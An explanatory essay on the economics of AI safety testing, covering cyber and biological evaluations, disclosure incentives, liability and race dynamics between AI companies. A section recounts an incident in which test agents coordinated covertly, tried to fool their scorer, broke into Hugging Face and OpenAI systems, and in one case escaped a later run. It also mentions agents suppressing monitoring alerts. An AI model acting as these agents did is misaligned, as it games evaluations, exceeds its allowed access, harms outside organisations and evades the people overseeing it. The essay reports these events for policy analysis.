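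Security researchers have the same difficulty, because a request to exploit a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief. With its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced attack requests. This helps keep criminals from misusing the model, but it also makes the model nearly useless to a professional whom a bank has hired to attack its network. Programmes for vetted users, such as Daybreak, win back some of these customers, but the company has to pay staff to check applicants, and students or independent researchers without institutional backing may find it hard to qualify.

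### How a cyber test led to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a cyber test at OpenAI damaged another company. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. Because this was a capability test, OpenAI ran its models without many of the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks and that some tasks may have no solution.

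The trouble began during training runs in May, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) started leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By the end of the month, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to cut them off from it. One team at OpenAI saw signs of both. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security staff who dealt with the crash did not realise that agents had been communicating through the service. They rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

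On 8 July OpenAI started new ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

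The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers the next day, apparently to find records showing how the scorer worked. About 700 agents eventually took part. Some noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and a few refused. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

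Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 recorded actions. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning in more than a thousand transcripts, which makes their account of why the agents attacked more convincing, though they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on a single week. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

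OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

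The damage was limited, considering how deeply the agents had penetrated the servers. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cyber tests. The same methods could do far more harm against a hospital or a bank.

Much of this was avoidable, because OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. OpenAI also found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Testers can't simply adopt those protections when measuring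 a model's capabilities, but they can use monitoring, which leaves the model's abilities intact.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's response included pauses in training. The company gives no total cost but acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

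### Other breaches, and the official response

Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of tests. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A harmful software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests. Stopping tests prevents more such accidents, but the company learns less about its newest models during the halt.

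IBTimes UK reports that after OpenAI tightened its security, an agent still escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Republicans and Democrats made separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. Answering such demands takes time from lawyers and from the engineers who understand what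 happened and would otherwise be working on repairs.

Also in October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov, it contains ten voluntary practices, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It advises developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, notify the government, and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. The last of these applies directly to early July, when OpenAI rebuilt its software service and restarted the tests without understanding how the agents had been using it. Following the guidance would make tests slower and more expensive, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

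Congress may treat accidents during tests more leniently than other accidents. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and allow fines of up to $2 million a day. But the bill only covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). As written, it might not apply to the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. There is a case for exempting tests, since a company that must report every failed experiment has a reason to run fewer of them. But an exemption that covers attacks on outsiders goes too far, because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test.

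### Written findings as evidence

Tests produce scores, transcripts, staff messages and a system card. If the model later causes harm, these records can help show what the company knew. A company that never measured a model's ability to attack networks can say that an attack surprised it, which is much harder for a company with a high score on file. California Attorney General Bonta reasons this way in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment.

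Findings can also support a claim of deception if they contradict what the company has told the public. Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were misleading, citing the company's own research. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how the lawsuit uses both findings. The state was using them within weeks of OpenAI publishing them voluntarily.

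Small differences in wording can matter in such a case. According to Forlini, OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the breach that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should" instead. A defence lawyer would much prefer "could", since "should" comes close to admitting a failure of care.

Withholding findings is also risky. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but it had told investigators of more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. Bonta presents the gap, along with OpenAI's limited answers to his subpoenas, as evidence that the company is hiding something. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and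 independent reports.

In other cases, critics have relied on documents that companies had to publish or had promised to publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's safety framework with its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged in February that the company broke California's SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

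A company's opponents can also use its staff's candid remarks against it. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company evaluated its GPT-4o model in one week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled employees who wanted more time. It quotes OpenAI's safety team, which later called the process "squeezed", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A company that reads this may tell its testers to write less down, which would leave it a poorer record to learn from when something goes wrong.

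Plaintiffs can use even the risk warnings that securities law requires as evidence against a company. In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a statement in Anthropic's share-sale filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a company could not rely on insurance for the largest risks, and thorough testing would be one of the few ways left to reduce them.

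The cost of these lawsuits is uncertain because the allegations, including California's against OpenAI, have not been tested in court. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. The other remedies California seeks could do OpenAI far more harm. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants court orders that could change how the company trains and tests its models.

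Good records can also protect a company by providing evidence of reasonable care, if they show that it found a danger, added a safeguard and checked that the safeguard worked. American courts generally don't allow a repair made after an accident to count as proof of negligence, which removes one reason to leave a fault alone. The rule protects a report on what went wrong less reliably. Records do the most damage when they show that a company found a serious danger and changed nothing.

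### Biological findings and the difference from cyber

Some biological findings are unsafe to publish at all. A tester who finds a software flaw can usually describe it once the owner has fixed it. A person's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed in the same way, so a biological finding can remain dangerous for years. An attacker who read a detailed account of where a model helped and where it made mistakes would learn which parts of the work to give it and which of its advice to check. Companies can publish overall scores and a general description of the method, and show the details privately to government scientists.

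This secrecy lowers the value of the test to the company. Readers can't tell whether a developer left out details for good reason or to hide a weak test. Outsiders also lose the chance to find errors. Rodriguez and colleagues could reanalyse the trial by Hong and colleagues only because they had the transcripts and notebooks. Nobody could safely share such records as widely if the task involved a real weapon.

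A cyber range is expensive to build but cheap to reuse until models solve it. A biological laboratory trial requires new participants and weeks of supervised work each time, and companies may have replaced the models by the time the results appear. The danger of an accident is greater in cyber testing, because an agent can act on the systems it reaches without human help. In a biological trial, people carry out each step and staff can stop them, so the main hazards are the information the trial produces and the skills the participants learn.

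A company that wants to avoid accidents will spend its money differently on cyber and biological tests. Cyber tests need isolated computers, constant monitoring, and staff with the authority to stop a run at night. Biological tests need secure storage for the results, harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms, and enough time to finish the experiment.

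## When does it pay a company not to test?

An invented example shows how a company might weigh these gains and costs. A company has finished a model that will earn it 100 (say, in millions of dollars) on release. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Testing costs 2, and the delay costs another 3. If the test finds danger, the company can add safeguards for 25. A dangerous model without safeguards causes 400 in harm. The test is never wrong, the safeguards always work, and the company has no rivals.

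The company bears only part of the harm, through liability, lost business or regulation. This fraction is its borne share, b. The rest falls on other people, such as the staff and patients of a hospital hit by a cyberattack. The hospital may never find out which model the attacker used, in which case it has no AI company to sue.

### The two thresholds

If the company releases the model untested, it earns 100 and can expect harm of 80 (a 20% chance of 400). It bears a share b of that harm, so untested release is worth 100 − 80b. If it tests, it pays 5 for the test and has a 20% chance of paying 25 for safeguards, which costs another 5 on average. Testing is therefore worth 90, and is more profitable than untested release only if 80b is more than 10, meaning the company bears more than 12.5% of the harm.

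Suppose the company already knows the model is dangerous, perhaps because an engineer discovered it by accident. Safeguards cost 25 and save the company 400b, so it adds them if b is above 6.25%.

A company that bears between 6.25% and 12.5% of the loss would add safeguards if it knew of a danger, but it will not pay to find out. At 10%, a company that knew of a danger would spend 25 on safeguards to avoid a loss of 40, saving 15. But the test has only a one-in-five chance of finding anything, so the expected saving is 3, which is less than the 5 that the test and delay cost. This deliberate ignorance doesn't require anyone at the company to be indifferent to a danger they know about.

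| Borne share | Untested release | Test, then safeguards if needed | Known danger, no safeguards | Known danger, safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| 10% | 92 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| 15% | 88 | 90 | 40 | 75 |
| 100% (society) | 20 | 90 | −300 | 75 |

Society as a whole bears all the harm, so untested release is worth 20 to it and testing is worth 90. A company that bears 10% of the harm gains 2 by skipping the test, and society as a whole loses 70.

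The gap between the thresholds grows as danger becomes less likely, because the company pays for every test but benefits only when a test finds something. If the chance of danger were 2% instead of 20%, testing would pay only if the company bore more than 68.75% of the harm, although it would still act on a known danger if it bore more than 6.25%. Society would still gain from the test, but only by 2.5.

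A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so harm beyond that amount gives it no further financial reason to test. This matters most in biology, where a disaster may be unlikely but enormous. If an outbreak did ten times as much damage as the company's entire value, the company would bear at most 10% of it, whatever a court ordered.

Cyber testing has a commercial advantage because a high capability score can attract customers. If the score brought in 5 of extra sales, those sales would cover the cost of the test and the delay. The company would then test whenever it bore more than 6.25% of the losses from misuse, and there would no longer be a range in which it prefers not to know the result.

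### Why punishing known dangers is not enough

A legislature might respond by fining any company that finds a danger and releases the model without safeguards. Suppose the fine is 1,000. A company with a borne share of 10% still gets 92 from releasing without testing and 90 from testing. If it doesn't test, it never learns of the danger, so the fine never applies.

Such a fine can even reduce testing. A company with a borne share of 5% might expect a good cyber score to bring in 5.5 of extra sales. Without the fine, it would test the model, advertise the score and add no safeguards even if it found a danger. That is worth 96.5 on average, compared with 96 for releasing the model untested. With the fine, it would have to add safeguards after a bad result, which would lower the value of testing to 95.5. The company would then release the model untested, leaving the public no safer and nobody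 aware of whether the model was dangerous.

The fine helps if something else makes the company test, such as a legal duty or a large customer's demand. A penalty that also covered companies that should have tested but didn't would, by contrast, make releasing an untested model less attractive.

### Why silence should look like bad news

So far the example has left out what customers learn. If customers prefer safe models, a company with a clean result has a reason to publish it, and customers may become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing.

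Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a seller who sells apples by the box. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the true number, even if he is the only seller in the market.

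By this argument, the AI company with the safest model would publish its results first. The company with the next safest model would then publish too, because customers would otherwise group its model with the worse ones, and so on until only the most dangerous model had no published results. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened reliably, no law would be needed to make companies publish.

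*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. Milgrom points out that the argument assumes buyers can check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." Grossman's buyers likewise know that the seller has counted the apples, but AI companies' customers often don't know which tests a company has run.

### How a company can hide a bad result

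Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

A second invented example shows how this could work for AI testing. Suppose 100 companies each have one model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. Half can test at a cost of 5, and the other half cannot afford to test. Of the 50 that test, 40 find nothing wrong and publish their results. The other 10 find danger, have no way to fix it, and keep quiet. That leaves 60 silent companies, and about 20 of them have dangerous models, including about 10 that never tested and don't know it. Customers who work this out will assume that a silent company's model has a 33% chance of being dangerous. That estimate is too high for the companies that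 never tested and far too low for those hiding a bad result.

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010), a company that stays silent about its result loses some customers, but if the result is bad enough, it would lose more by publishing.

A company can also hide a bad result if its tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, which buyers then can't distinguish from an inconclusive one. AI testing produces many unclear results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A less careful company could keep quiet about a bad result and let outsiders assume the test was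 inconclusive.

Publishing also puts little pressure on a company if readers can't judge what it publishes. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of a salesman's facts, the salesman will present the most favourable ones. A system card may contain dozens of scores, and most customers will read only a few. Buyers may also not look for results they could understand. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review by Dranove and Jin, notes that restaurants have usually not displayed their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to.

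Companies can also choose a test that reveals little. According to *Test Design*, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide, and a public authority could help by raising the standard for a pass. A statement that a model is below a company's threshold is a pass/fail result. Readers can't tell from it how close the model came to the threshold, which the company usually sets itself.

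Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. A high cyber score can help sell a model, so a company may publish one eagerly while keeping quiet about weak safeguards.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A law could stop companies from withholding test results by making them publish whatever they find, but they could then avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to disclose every finding.

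The 100 companies show how large this effect can be. Suppose each percentage point of perceived danger costs a company 0.3 in sales. If publication is voluntary, a silent company loses 10. A company that tests has an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 10, so it loses 2 on average. Testing therefore saves the company an average of 8 in sales, which is more than the test's cost of 5.

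If the law instead requires companies to publish every result and the state enforces this perfectly, customers know that a company that publishes nothing has not tested. They assume a 20% chance of danger, and the company loses 6. A company that tests still has an 80% chance of losing nothing, but it has a 20% chance of a bad result, in which case customers know for certain that its model is dangerous and it loses 30. Its average loss is also 6. No company tests, because testing still costs 5 and no longer reduces the average loss.

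Real companies would probably not stop testing altogether. Polinsky and Shavell find that information about a product's risk still has some value to a company that must publish it, because it helps the company set a better price. But the information is always less valuable to the company than under voluntary disclosure, so companies learn less, though they must show customers everything they find. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

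The effect can occur even when testing is free. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a seller who can test at no cost will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers have reason to suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. A duty to disclose any results lets a seller stay ignorant, because buyers will believe that a silent seller hasn't tested.

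Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. He finds that sellers who may withhold what they learn have too strong an incentive to gather information, and that society does better if they must disclose it. He distinguishes information that makes an asset more valuable from mere foreknowledge, which may help one side get a better price without creating any value. A test that leads a company to repair a filter provides the first kind, while a test run only to impress customers may be closer to the second, so losing it would matter less.

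Shavell's conclusion also depends on what the seller knows at the start. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when sellers know more than buyers even before investigating, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal and voluntary disclosure can be better. AI companies are often in this position because they watch a model's abilities develop during training.

A duty to publish test results can discourage a company from testing, but not if the state can control the testing itself. The EU AI Act requires companies to test as well as report, so it should discourage testing less than California's SB 53 does, which prescribes no test. Polinsky and Shavell say that disclosure should be compulsory when the state can control testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They mention a US rule that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier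 one.

Second, the effect depends on who pays for harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to study the risk, so Polinsky and Shavell find that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care. In their analysis, companies take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear the harm and it matters again whether disclosure is mandatory.

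### Where AI companies don't fit the theory

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the harm falls on customers, but the victims of a cyberattack or an outbreak may never have used the model, and customers may care little about a danger to strangers. Publishing a bad result might therefore reduce the company's sales only slightly, which weakens both the pressure to publish clean results and the temptation to avoid testing. Employees, insurers and officials may react more strongly than customers do. Strict liability also works less well when the victims are strangers, because they may be unable to trace the harm to a model, and the company may be unable to pay.

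The first example assumed a perfect test, but real tests miss dangers. Suppose the company could also run a quick test that costs 1, including the delay, and finds half of all dangers. This would be its most profitable choice if it bore between 8.75% and 16.25% of the harm. Up to 12.5%, the quick test is an improvement, because the company would otherwise not test at all. Above 12.5%, it replaces a thorough test. The quick test is worth 56.5 to society, compared with 20 for untested release and 90 for thorough testing.

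Unclear results also make testing less attractive to a company that adds safeguards whenever a test cannot rule out danger, even though this policy protects the public once a test has been run. If a quarter of safe models had unclear results and the company added safeguards to all of them, the value of testing would fall from 90 to 85, and the company would test only if its borne share were above 18.75%.

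Real safeguards are imperfect too. If they prevented only 80% of the harm, the threshold for testing would rise from 12.5% to about 15.6%. But some safeguards, such as Anthropic's redesigned filters, have become much cheaper. If safeguards cost 5 instead of 25, protecting every model without a capability test would be worth 95 to the company, slightly more than the 94 from testing first. Skipping the capability test would then be reasonable, provided the company had tested the safeguards well enough to know they worked.

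The examples also assume that the company cares only about profit. Some founders say they started or joined AI companies because they feared what the technology could do, and decisions such as Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model are consistent with that. Even modest concern for others can change the result. If a company's borne share is 5% and its leaders give harm to outsiders a tenth of the weight they give the company's own losses, they will act as if the borne share were 14.5%, which is high enough for them to test.

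But founders who care about safety may also be confident that their own model is safe. If the same leaders put the chance of danger at 10% instead of 20%, testing would seem worthwhile to them only above 18.75%, and they would skip it. They may also believe that the world is safer if their company stays ahead of less careful ones. If that belief led them to count the delay as a loss of 6 instead of 3, the threshold would be 16.25%, and again they would not test.

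## Does competition weaken testing?

The company in the first invented example had no rivals, and a delay cost it only 3. Suppose instead that a rival may release a similar model first and keep many of the customers it wins, so the delay costs 15. Testing is then worth 78 to the company (100, minus 2 for the test, 15 for the delay and an average of 5 for safeguards), while untested release is still worth 100 − 80b, where b is the share of the harm the company bears. The company now does better by testing only if it bears more than 27.5% of the harm, up from 12.5%, although the model is as dangerous as before.

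Suppose the rival has the same choice, the two companies are identical, and each bears 20% of the harm its own model causes. If both test, neither gets ahead, so the delay costs each only the original 3. If only one tests, it also loses 12 in sales to the other. The table shows what one company earns.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases untested |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 90 | 78 |
| Company releases untested | 96 | 84 |

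The company earns 6 more by skipping the test, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both skip it and earn 84 each, when they could have earned 90 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, it arises whenever the borne share is between 12.5% and 27.5%. Below that range, the companies would be no better off if both tested, and above it, each tests whatever the other does. A company inside the range could sincerely support a law requiring everyone to test and still skip its own test until the law passed.

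The dilemma depends on a company losing 12 by coming second. It would disappear if customers waited for the slower company or came back to it later.

### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for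 it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because a small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

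Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Take full enmity and let μ be 2, so that ability can separate two teams by twice as much as dropping every precaution can. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team's ability is public, a leader far ahead of the second-place team can be completely safe and still win, but a leader with a narrow lead has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

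Having more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The result about knowledge weakens the case for companies publishing their capability scores, because rivals can use the scores to see how close they are. Keeping the scores secret would hide little in practice, though, because companies can try each other's models once they are on sale.

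The race model describes AI companies only roughly. It assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. It also assumes that a disaster would be equally bad for every team. A company that would bear only a small share of the harm has even less reason for caution than the teams in the model. But the model also leaves out customers, regulators and courts, which can punish a company for carelessness.

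### When rivals might both be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies could escape a race of this kind. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, while still competing on everything else. They identify five conditions that make it more likely, and each corresponds to something in the invented example:

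- The company is confident that its rival will test too.
- Both do well when both test (the 90).
- A company that tests alone does not lose much (the 78 is not far below what it would otherwise earn).
- A company that skips the test while its rival runs one does not gain much (the 96 is not far above 90).
- Both do badly when neither tests (the 84 is low).

With the numbers in the table, a company gains 6 by skipping the test whatever its rival does, so confidence that the rival will test doesn't change its best choice. But suppose customers avoid an untested model when a tested one is on sale, and the company that skipped the test loses 9 as a result. Its payoff falls from 96 to 87, and a company then does better by testing if it believes its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. The companies could then settle into both testing or both skipping, depending largely on what each expects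 of the other. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can build confidence in each other by being open about what they do, and that repeated dealings help because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate.

They also consider why drug companies don't usually compete by cutting back on safety, even though every week of delay loses them money. They attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which make a drug company pay for more of the harm it causes. In the example, this would mean raising the share of harm a company bears above 27.5%, at which point it tests whether or not its rival does.

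### The race experiment of 2026

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was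 proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people facing 90% would be more careful than people facing 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

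The rules may explain why the threat of a 90% risk had so little effect. Only players who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds faced that risk. A player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%. That is worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, they found in their simpler analysis that participants whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it too. For participants who had just chosen Safe, the figure was 1.9 in a more detailed analysis and 1.3 in another that allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe than others. The 1.3 figure was just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe,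 each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a lead was estimated to raise the odds slightly.

The researchers found these patterns after seeing the data, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. An important difference from AI testing is that an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, while a company that skips a test mainly endangers other people. Companies also make decisions through managers, lawyers and engineers who have much more than £2 at stake. The experiment gives some support to the idea that one careless competitor makes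 others careless, but little evidence of how strong that effect would be among AI companies.

### Has testing become shorter?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities. They estimated a 16.6% chance that, without further precautions, such races would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates are informed opinion about the future and don't measure how competition has affected testing.

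The best-known evidence on whether competition weakens testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report about OpenAI. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of its newer model, o3, days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

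OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the versions were almost identical.

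The reply about automation is convincing for question sets, but not for expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. OpenAI's earlier versions may well have been nearly identical, but AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview show that earlier versions aren't always.

The shorter schedules may also have a cause other than competition. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios in July 2026 that outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for access and therefore "have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing periods and limited access both follow from this. If he is right, a company with no rivals might still give testers little time, because they couldn't demand more.

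It is also unclear whether testing time has kept falling. Axios doesn't identify the companies whose testers complained in 2026 of getting days instead of weeks. If OpenAI's testers already had only days in April 2025, the later complaint may concern other companies, or OpenAI may have allowed more time and then cut it again. If Florida is right that GPT-4o was evaluated in one week in 2024, short evaluations began earlier than the Financial Times report suggests.

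The quality of a test also depends on what access testers get, not only on how long they have. OpenAI says in an account of its external testing that it has given cyber and biology testers early versions of its models, both with and without safeguards. A tester who has an unrestricted model for a week may learn more about its capabilities than one who has the public version for a month.

The reports make it likely that OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025 and that competition was one of the reasons. They can't show how many dangers the longer tests would have found, and they don't show that the whole industry did the same.

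Competitive pressure affects slow tests most, so it is a bigger problem for biological testing than for cyber testing. A company in a hurry would drop an eight-week laboratory trial well before it dropped a cyber test whose score helps sell the model.

### Pressure from open-weight models

Open-weight models add to the pressure to release quickly because other firms can run them without paying the developer's prices. A company with a closed model can charge more mainly while its model is better, and Mozilla estimates that this lead lasts just over four months. Each week of delay uses up about 6% of the lead, so an eight-week laboratory trial would use up almost half. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. If a company held back a finished model for that long, customers could have been using an equally good open-weight model for nearly two months before the release.

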